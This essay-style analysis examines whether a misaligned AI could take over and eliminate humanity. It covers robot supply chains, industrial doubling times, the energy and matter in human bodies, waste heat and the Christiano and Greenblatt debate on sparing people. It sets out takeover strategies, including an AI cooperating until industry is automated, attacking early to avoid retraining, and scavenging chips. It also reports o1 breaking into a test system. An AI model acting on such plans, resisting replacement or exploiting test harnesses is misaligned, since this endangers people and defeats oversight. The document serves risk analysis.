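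Some surprises come from the instruments. When Moriarty's group imaged a sheet of molecules, bright lines appeared exactly where the group expected hydrogen bonds. The group attributed the lines to the way electrons shift as the probe approaches. Theorists in Prague then showed that a simple model in which the end of the probe bends as it passes over the molecules could produce almost the same lines. Alonso Perez and colleagues now treat the lines as artefacts. A superintelligence might have thought of the bending probe immediately, but it would still have needed someone to build the microscope and make the images.

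AI systems already run some laboratories without much help. *Qumus* (2026) describes one that responds to a typed request for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by planning the work, peeling flakes from raw material and searching until it finds a suitable one. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, a project with Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 and a chemistry company's automated laboratory to conceive and validate a new way of making drug-like molecules in 31 days. That is very quick for chemistry, but it is one process that uses familiar ingredients, and a self-replicator would need a great many new processes.

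Designing something is also easier than finding a way to make it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched by computer for new materials that could help cool chips. Each model found between 1.3 and 4.0 per run, but across all seven models, only one material had a plausible recipe for making it. Newer models will do better, but this gap is a reason not to treat a design that works in simulation as nearly finished.

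One of titotal's readers argued that critics should ask whether a million superintelligences could do in a few years what may well take human researchers many decades. The reader put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent, and of one made from diamondoid at about 5 percent, but called both figures wild guesses. titotal agreed that a self-replicator more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible, but doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent one within a year. An AI that used human laboratories would have to work at their pace, and one that did without people would first have to build automated laboratories, which could easily take more than a year.

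The reader imagined these superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them. titotal replied that if an AI can invent molecular machines only after defeating humanity, it can't use them to defeat humanity. The same objection applies to an AI that must first acquire a country's worth of laboratories. Unless testing is as brief as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the AI would have to take power with machines that people already know how to build.

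## Factories, robots and the supply chains an AI would need

Without molecular machines, an AI would depend on the same industry that people do. Technicians maintain the data centres that house its chips, and human crews keep the electricity flowing. Replacing a failed chip takes the work of many companies. An AI that killed people before it could do all this work itself would soon stop running.

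Without staff, electricity would probably fail first, within days or weeks on most grids. Operators balance supply and demand from minute to minute, many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and crews have to repair lines brought down by storms. Chips would last longer. If a tenth of those still working failed each year, about half would remain after six and a half years. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries could survive the loss of the grid, since panels can produce power for decades, but it would have fewer chips every year until it could make new ones.

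### Replacing one chip

Suppose the AI needs one new processor of the kind Nvidia sells for data centres. Nvidia designs these chips, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, on discs of extremely pure silicon called wafers. A wafer spends roughly three months in the plant and goes through hundreds of steps, as machines add thin layers of material, print patterns on them and etch parts away.

The hardest machine to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Inside, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors then guide the light to the wafer.

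| What the chip needs | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), with lasers from Trumpf and mirrors from Zeiss (both Germany) |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Assembly into servers | Foxconn, Quanta and others (Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries) |

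Each of these companies has its own suppliers, and ASML has thousands. The plants also need very pure water, gases and chemicals, and engineers who can work out why a batch has failed. An AI might learn much of what the engineers know from documents and sensor data, but it would still need a person or machine to replace a broken pump.

### Letting people build it

An AI that understood this would have good reason not to attack early. It could cooperate, like Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, until industry could run without people. In this scenario, automating the economy is the hard part, and any attack would come after that.

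People already want to automate industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the financial incentive. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. If such an AI controlled a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, the robot would save $720 a day and pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder thinks it would be very hard to ban such robots everywhere. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and a country that refused them would soon have far less industry than its rivals.

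The six-week figure assumes a robot as useful as a person. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for clothing factories, estimates that one of its current machines would pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is still an attractive investment. Governments are also encouraging automation. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the center of its industrial system.

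An AI might gain access to automated factories without seizing any, but it would not necessarily control them. Their owners could still cut the power or change the software, and different companies may use different AIs. To take over, the AI would have to keep enough factories running while people tried to stop it. Gradual automation would make that easier, because it removes workers who might notice something odd or refuse an order.

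Waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so an AI that waited ten years might no longer exist or might have different aims by then. It could try to pass its aims on to its successors, but that might not work. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next year might therefore attack early, even with a poor chance of success. Such an attack would probably fail because the AI would still depend on human industry, but it could kill a great many people anyway.

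### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Companies installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of them in China. In November 2026 the federation put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or one for about every 66 workers. South Korea, the most automated country, has one for about every nine.

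Most of these machines are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, but there are far fewer of them, and the counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) cites another market research firm's figure of nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, as Tao and Zhang report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), but it may define humanoids more broadly.

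More than 60 percent of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. Factories installed roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months in 2025.

Humanoids do best on a single repeated task. Xinhua reports that Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 percent of the time when handling one type of product and cloth. Another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer, though a robot that failed on average once in every 800 tasks would have about a 6 percent chance of doing the same. Aitu's general manager said that humanoids could not yet run a whole production flow without human involvement.

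Robots do worse in places they have not seen before. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds, and they finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version that had not trained on Figure's data about human behaviour did so in 9 percent. This is rapid progress, but a robot that fails to finish nearly half its household tasks isn't ready to maintain a power station by itself.

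Some factories already run for long periods with few people. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, uses robots to help make new robots and can leave some of its production unattended for weeks. Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on the lines that build their humanoids, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Data centres also need few staff once they are running, but companies are building them rapidly in 2026, which takes large crews of electricians, pipefitters and builders.

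A plant with almost no workers may still buy its steel, chips and transport from firms with many. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* therefore looks at the share of a product's price that goes to capital instead of labour across its whole supply chain. If no human worked at any stage, nothing would go to labour. That share is a much better guide to whether industry could manage without people than a count of robots.

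### How fast robots could build robots

If robots can do all the work of making more robots, their number grows in the same way as a colony of bacteria:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

N0 is the number of robots at the start, t is the time that has passed, and T is the doubling time. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 = 1,024.

| Doubling time (T) | Time from one million robots to one billion |
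|---|---|
| 8 years | 80 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |

The eight-year row matches the 9 percent growth in industrial robots in 2025. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, or doubled about every six months. But people in ordinary factories built those humanoids, and new industries often grow quickly from a small base. The supply of workers eventually slows growth in ordinary industries, and robots that build robots would remove that limit.

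In the long run, robot production can grow only as fast as the slowest essential part of its supply chain. Suppose robot factories could double their output every three months, but chip plants could double theirs only every two years. If the chip plants could initially make enough chips for eight million robots, they would need seven doublings, or 14 years, to make enough for a billion, however fast the robot factories could grow. An AI could shorten this by designing robots that need fewer chips or by taking chips from other uses, but eventually another part of the supply chain would limit growth.

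Energy sets a similar limit. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If an economy ran entirely on such panels and used all their output to make more, leaving none for robots, it could double no faster than about once every eight months (0.69 × 12 months, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

### Estimates of the doubling time

The most detailed published estimates come from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. The calculation assumes AI can do all human work, but otherwise uses American production methods from 2017 with no new technology.

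The next table adds one complication at a time. The middle column assumes factories run day and night but stop for maintenance, and the last column assumes they never stop.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | T with normal stops | T with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each and computing has a price | 11 months | 7 months |
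| Mining and energy cost more | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to be ready | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder estimates that mining copper and similar metals from poorer deposits would take two to three times as much equipment, but this would slow growth only slightly because mining is such a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough industry to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. With normal stops, switching entirely to solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting the delays and consumption in the last two rows.

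Construction delays matter more. If buildings took an average of two years to become useful after the materials were committed, the 11 months would become about 17. Binder expects shorter delays, citing Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which was built in 168 days. But a leading chip plant takes much longer to build than a car factory, and input-output tables group the plant's specialised equipment with simpler machinery. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. Nobody in America makes EUV machines, so the model in effect assumes that American industry could make them by the same methods it uses for other equipment.

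The table also describes an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, while today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. In the 2026 essay, Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers changes that would speed up growth, such as cheaper equipment that lasts only a few years and factories with no facilities for human workers.

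*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot economy doubles about once a year at first and faster as technology improves. Molecular manufacturing comes last, with doubling times of days or weeks. Because the first stage requires people who follow an AI's instructions but no capable robots, an AI could have a large influence over industry well before industry could run without people.

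These estimates agree partly because they share the assumption of full automation. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would dramatically raise growth. But someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a Forethought interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables estimate how quickly industry would grow if it were fully automated, without estimating whether that will happen.

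Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that "weak links" would slow the explosion. If production needs every task in a chain, automating most of them raises output only until the remaining tasks limit it. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen could switch to it, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

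This is a fair reply about economic growth, but it assumes that people are alive and willing to work. Automating 95 percent of tasks could make an economy enormously richer, but an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to do the other 5 percent and could be unable to survive.

### Could an AI get by with less?

Some people think logistics would constrain even a superintelligence if it lost human help before industry could run without people. Modern industry consists of thousands of firms that have to deliver to one another on time, they argue, so an attack that removed the people who run them would break the system the AI wanted to take over. Those most pessimistic about the AI's prospects think rebuilding would take centuries, because people have already mined the easiest ores and the AI would have little computing power left.

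Others reply that the AI would not need to keep the human economy going. In the simplest version of this scenario, one AI as capable as a brilliant human runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search homes and data centres for more chips and panels, and each chip can run another copy of the AI. They also build and repair other robots from salvaged parts. The AI could search for hundreds of millions of chips and would have years before most of them failed. Some sceptics accept that this might work if the panels did not depend on the grid, but expect it to be very slow.

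The story assumes that one processor is enough to run a human-level AI. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. An eight-processor server performs about 30 × 10^15 calculations a second. At the central estimate, each processor could run three or four copies. At the high end, a single copy would need about 27 processors, so the AI could run far fewer copies on the same salvaged hardware.

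The AI would eventually have to make chips, and defenders of this scenario expect it to find a much simpler supply chain than ours. Human companies choose the methods that make chips most cheaply, which are not always the easiest to set up. Electron-beam lithography, for example, draws patterns with a beam of electrons. Laboratories already use it, it can draw finer details than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the machines are far easier to build. Companies don't use it to mass-produce chips because it is extremely slow. A machine might need days to draw what an EUV machine prints in under a minute, so matching one EUV machine could take thousands of them. This would ruin a company with competitors, but an AI with plenty of time and robots could build warehouses full of these machines.

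This is a good reason not to treat ASML as indispensable. But printing is only one part of making a chip, and the AI would also need simpler ways to purify silicon, deposit thin layers and etch them. To get each of these working, it would need robots that can handle unfamiliar repairs, which the humanoids of 2026 mostly can't. Binder argues that robots lack skilled control more than good hardware, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them. If so, a much more capable AI might do a lot with fairly ordinary machines.

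An AI could probably rebuild some kind of industry if it had decades and nobody interfered, but it is much less clear that nobody would. A plan that depends on scavenging panels and chips works only if no organised group of survivors is left to destroy them.

### Will people hand over the factories?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has long argued that a rogue AI would lack the physical means to win. In 2023 he observed that few if any robots could repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. He also doubted that an AI with a trillion dollars could build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were building and report it. Building on a remote island would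 first require a port and an airport. Many small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee doubts they could produce the heavy weapons needed to win a global war.

Lee's objections are strong against an AI that tries to build its own industry in secret, but much weaker against one that waits for companies to build it openly. An AI company that wants to open a robot factory will have a real chief executive and a legitimate reason, and local officials may offer it a tax break. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposes not letting it control weapons and key infrastructure. Critics reply that this would mean giving up much of the benefit of automation, and that some companies and countries would refuse.

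Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the handover to be slow even without such a policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around it and trained workers differently, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

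Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion but not prevent it. People took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, and for a company, adding AI workers would be more like hiring skilled staff than installing a new kind of machine. Software is easier to adopt, however, because using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a factory. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations of industrial robots to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. That growth looks like that of a normal technology, though an industry forecast would probably miss a sudden change.

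A slow handover would give people more time to find out whether their AI systems were trustworthy. It would protect them for longer if they kept doing some job that the rest of industry could not run without, such as repairing the grid or servicing chip plants, because an AI that depended on them could not safely get rid of them. But the last human stage in an automated supply chain would be its slowest and most expensive, so every company and government in a hurry would have a reason to automate it.

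## Human bodies as matter and fuel: the quantities

Suppose an AI controls an industry that no longer needs people. According to Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, it would have a reason to kill them, because it could use the matter in their bodies. Taken literally, this is a claim about quantities, most of which are easy to find.

### How much matter

Walpole, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2012), in *The weight of nations*, estimated that the world's adults weighed 287 million tonnes in 2005, or 62 kg each on average. Children weigh less, so 50 kg is a reasonable average for people of all ages. For the 8.2 billion people now alive, that gives

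8.2 × 10^9 × 50 kg = 4.1 × 10^11 kg

or about 0.4 billion tonnes. A separate count gives nearly the same answer. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the carbon in every major group of living things and put the human share at 0.06 billion tonnes. Carbon is about a sixth of a person's weight, according to Associated Press' *Humans account for little next to plants, worms, bugs* (2018), which implies a total of 0.36 billion tonnes at a time when there were fewer people.

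The Earth's crust weighs about 2.8 × 10^22 kg, and the combined mass of all living people is roughly 1.5 parts in 10^11 of that. This is about the ratio of a fine grain of sand to a one-tonne boulder.

Bodies are also a poor source of raw materials. They consist mostly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are abundant in air, water and rock. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2* lists 750 billion tonnes of carbon in the air and 607 billion in coal, each at least 10,000 times as much as people contain. An AI building chips and robots would need silicon, copper, aluminium and iron. A person contains 3 or 4 grams of iron, so all of humanity contains about 30,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in under ten minutes.

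Buildings and machines would be a much better source of material than human bodies. *The mother of all battles* summarises work by Elhacham and colleagues, who found that human-made material now weighs about as much as all living things, and that people produce roughly their own weight in it every week. An AI that had taken over the factories could produce as much mass as all human bodies contain in about a week.

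### How much energy

The energy in a human body is a question that archaeologists have studied, because they wanted to know whether prehistoric cannibals ate one another for food. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, used chemical analyses of four men and arrived at about 144,000 kilocalories for a body of 66 kg. That is 600 megajoules (MJ), or about 460 MJ for a body of 50 kg. For everyone alive, the total is

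8.2 × 10^9 × 4.6 × 10^8 J = 3.8 × 10^18 J

Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1.7 × 10^17 watts, so it delivers this much energy in 22 seconds. Four men are a small sample, and burning a body releases somewhat more energy than digesting it, but even a generous 700 MJ per person would raise the time only to 33 seconds. People are also about two-thirds water, and boiling it off would use nearly a fifth of the energy.

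The rest of the living world holds far more energy than human bodies do. Bar-On and colleagues put the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes, although the true figure could be 1.7 times higher or lower. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* converts carbon to dry matter by multiplying by two, and dry plant matter releases about 20 MJ per kilogram when it burns. The biosphere therefore stores about 2.2 × 10^22 joules.

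The next table compares these stores with known fossil fuel reserves and with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors.

| Store of energy | Joules | Time for sunlight to deliver as much to the Earth | Time for people to use as much at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 3.8 × 10^18 | 22 seconds | 2 days |
| All living things | 2.2 × 10^22 | 35 hours | 34 years |
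| Coal, oil and gas reserves | 4 × 10^22 | 3 days | 60 years |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10^31 | 3 million years | 25 billion years |

People use far more energy than they contain. A living body runs on about 100 watts, so it uses as much energy as it stores in 53 days. The average person's share of the world's fuel and electricity is about 2,500 watts, which adds up to the same amount in two days. An AI that wanted energy would gain very little from burning people and a good deal from taking over the power stations and land that keep them alive.

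### Soares's reasons for taking it anyway

In his 2023 essay on why an AI would kill people, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for life would harvest the biosphere if it yielded more energy than it took to collect, even though the Sun offers far more. The AI would collect the Sun's energy as well. Extra energy early on would let it think, build, and send out probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach, so a faster start would let the AI reach more of them.

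As a rough guide to how much energy the biosphere offers, Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Bar-On and colleagues' figures make it possible to check. They put about 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land, which is 3.2 kg per square metre, or 6.3 kg of dry matter. Burning that releases 126 MJ. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, or 16 MJ a day:

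126 ÷ 16 ≈ 8

So his figure is about right for land but not for the whole globe, because the oceans hold very little living matter for their size. The global ratio is a little under 3, or about 1.5 if we count sunlight before the atmosphere reflects and absorbs some of it.

But burning the biosphere would provide energy only once, while sunlight arrives every day. If a power station converted 35 percent of the heat into electricity and a solar panel converted 20 percent of the sunlight, the panel would match the power station's total output in two weeks. Making a panel takes as much energy as it produces in a year, so the fuel would supply only about 4 percent of the energy needed to build one.

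The biosphere would be useful fuel for an AI that was in a great hurry and had an economy about the size of ours, but the AI would have to harvest forests all over the world, whereas coal is already concentrated in seams served by railways. The extra energy would make little difference to a much larger AI economy. The argument that an indifferent AI would take anything that yields a net gain is sound but incomplete, because the AI might have better uses for the machines and time. Human bodies would be among its lowest priorities because they are scattered and wet, and people would run away.

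Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people, which does not depend on using their atoms. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier to remove people than to secure everything the AI owns against whatever they might build next. Critics reply that an AI in firm control could use very little of its resources to watch everybody closely, perhaps with several AI guards per person, and make sure nobody built a rival. Both could be right at different times. An AI that had only just won, with few machines and many enemies, might need fewer resources to kill people than to guard them, and its own survival would also be most in doubt then.

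Some people point out that humanity has not killed all the cows. Soares answers that we can't yet rearrange a cow's matter into anything we would like better, and adds that the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars. The horses are the more useful comparison. Their owners rarely wanted the flesh, but they stopped breeding and feeding animals whose work no longer paid for their hay and pasture. Humans also need land for food, and could lose it to an AI that had no use for their bodies.

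### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. That heat could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the AI never touched a human body. A reader of Soares's essay thought this kind of damage from rapid industrial growth was more plausible and more important than the danger that an AI would enclose the Sun and cut off the Earth's light.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use before it overheated its planet. Their model rests on a simple balance. A planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If the atmosphere stays the same, the new temperature is therefore

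new temperature = old temperature × (1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

with temperatures in kelvin (K), which start at absolute zero. The sunlight arriving at the Earth carries 1,360 watts per square metre. Spread over the whole turning globe it averages a quarter of that, and the planet reflects about 30 percent, which leaves

1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre

Human energy use currently adds 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for greenhouse gas warming.

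If waste heat grew to equal the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. Its effective temperature, meaning how warm it looks from space, would go from 255 K to 303 K. The surface, which is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat, would go from 288 K to about 342 K (15°C to 69°C). Energy use would have to rise from 0.04 to 238 watts per square metre, a factor of about 5,950, which is between 12 and 13 doublings.

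People would be in serious danger well before that. Balbi and Lingam describe three thresholds, and their formula gives the energy use needed to reach each one.

| Warming of the surface | What happens | Energy use compared with today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Global biodiversity may collapse | 510 times | 9.0 |
| 12 K | Large areas become too hot for people | 1,060 times | 10.0 |
| 42 K | The planet may lose much of its water | 4,300 times | 12.1 |
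| 54 K | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 5,950 times | 12.5 |

These thresholds probably come sooner than the table implies, because the formula ignores the extra heat trapped by water vapour as the air warms and holds more of it. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with detailed climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

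At 2 percent growth a year, about the average since 1800, energy use takes about 315 years to double nine times. If it doubled every year, which is within the range of estimates for fully automated industry, it would take nine years. There would be little warning, because energy use would have to double more than six times before waste heat warmed the surface by even 1 K. The warming would reach about 6 K after the ninth doubling and 12 K a year later, although the oceans would delay the full effect by some years.

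The deuterium in the oceans could release thousands of times the energy needed to boil them away, so the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at least consistent with the energy available. This leaves open whether anyone can build reactors that burn ordinary deuterium cheaply.

An AI would have some reason to limit the heat, since computers are harder to cool on a hot planet. But many chips run at 80°C, and an AI could redesign equipment for a warmer climate much more easily than people could adapt their bodies or crops. It might stop heating the planet only at a temperature that suited its machines but killed nearly everyone.

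### Farmland

Solar power on the ground causes much less heating, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam count only the extra light that dark panels absorb and the ground would have reflected. Even perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would add only 102 watts per square metre, enough to warm it by about 27 K.

The trouble with panels is the space they take up. At 20 percent efficiency and 185 watts of sunlight, panels laid edge to edge produce about 37 watts per square metre. Today's total energy use is about 2 × 10^13 watts. Five doublings from there would require

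32 × 2 × 10^13 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 square metres

That is 17 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's cropland. Eight doublings would require nearly all the land on Earth. A solar-powered expansion would therefore compete with farmers for land several doublings before a fusion-powered one would overheat them.

The AI could start with deserts and put panels at sea, but this would not give people much more time. Each doubling needs as much new area as the existing panels cover, so an empty region the size of the Sahara would be enough for the first four doublings but not the fifth. People could also go hungry while the fields were still there, because about half the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, and an AI might want the natural gas used to make it.

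These figures assume that the AI keeps growing on Earth until it reaches a physical limit. If it stopped after three or four doublings, heat and land shortages would not have to kill anyone, and everyone would have much more energy if the AI shared it.

### Why not go to space?

Many people think an AI would leave Earth, which intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10^10 of the Sun's light. *On Eating the Sun* calls the Sun "the most nutritious thing that's reasonably close", because it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI could also get metal from asteroids without dealing with weather, mud or strong gravity. If it had reached the heat limit on Earth, it would have another reason to leave, because it could keep adding radiators in space.

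In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies with an analogy about Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it just because he is rich. Likewise, the solar system is so large that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, but that alone gives it no reason to. The AI would need to want something that sparing the Earth provides.

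This is a good reply to anyone who thinks abundance alone would protect people. It is less convincing as a prediction that the AI will use up the Earth, because some resources are harder to get than others. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 MJ, about seven times the energy stored in a kilogram of human body and three times the energy in a kilogram of dry wood, so neither would be worth shipping into space as fuel. The AI would have to use them on Earth, and the amount it used would depend on how long it stayed.

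An AI with compact self-copying machines might stay on Earth only briefly, because it could launch a few of them to the asteroids or Mercury and let them multiply there. An AI that depended on heavy industry would first need mines, chip plants and launch sites on Earth, perhaps for decades, and each would take land and power from people. The objection is therefore strongest for the technology that is furthest from existing. It also assumes that an AI would stop building on Earth once it could build in space, but it might continue for as long as that was worthwhile.

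An AI's move to space would not make people safe in the long run either. An AI trying to capture most of the Sun's output would surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and those between the Sun and the Earth would shade the Earth. By the same fourth-power rule, losing a tenth of the sunlight would cool the surface by about 7.5 K, more than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. Losing half would lower the average temperature to about −31°C, and crops would fail long before it got that cold.

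All this assumes an AI that seeks resources without limit. Yudkowsky calls this an implicit step in his own argument and gives two reasons for it. First, if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. Second, training on hard problems rewards persistence. He cites a hacking test in which the target program had failed to start. OpenAI's model o1 found an unintended way into the system running the test, started the program itself and had it print the answer.

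The commercial argument is persuasive about what companies will try to build. The o1 example is weaker support, because the model worked hard at one assigned task and then finished, and a machine can be persistent at a task without seeking a star's worth of energy. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would probably end up with many goals, at least one of which would likely benefit from a little more energy, however much the AI already had. If he is right, the AI would leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach Earth only if it cared about something there. It would lose so little energy through the gap that even slight concern might be enough.

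## Whether an AI in control would leave people alive

Suppose an AI has taken control and nobody can switch it off. Most people in this debate agree that if it had no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would probably die, mainly as a side effect of the heat and land use of its growing industry. They disagree about whether the AI would have some small reason to spare people, and whether a small reason would be enough.

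### What it would cost to spare people

Soares had argued that an indifferent AI would consume the biosphere because doing so yields a net gain. In a reply published alongside *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, asked how big that gain was. He guessed that killing people would increase the resources the AI could eventually reach by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for people to be alive or dead would decide whether the AI killed them.

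Most of the cost of sparing people is delay. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI's expansion by something closer to a month than a year. Delay costs the AI some of the galaxies it could have reached, but they move out of reach very slowly. As a rough guide,

share of resources lost ≈ length of delay ÷ time over which galaxies slip out of reach

If the second quantity is about five billion years, a one-year delay loses one part in 5 billion and a one-month delay loses one part in 60 billion. Both losses are within Christiano's range.

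A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend more than that on odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Ryan Greenblatt discussed the question at more length in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take even less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. An AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might therefore choose one of the options that use fewer resources. Greenblatt counts people in shelters and people who consent to live as software as survivors. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them against their will into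 someone very different.

### How people could die anyway

Greenblatt expects deaths from three causes. The AI might kill people to win or keep power, its industrial expansion might make the planet uninhabitable, or it might want people dead.

If an AI cared slightly about people, that concern would protect them mainly from being killed by its industrial expansion. If killing people raised the AI's chance of taking control by one percentage point, that gain would be worth ten million times more to it than the billionth of its resources it would give up to spare them. A weaker AI is more likely to face such a choice, because it would have more trouble taking control without killing anyone. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies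 would have a reason to avoid killing people.

An AI's slight concern for people may also fail to protect them from industrial expansion if the AI is impatient. If it discounted the future by 5 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by about 0.4 percent, roughly 250 million times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people.

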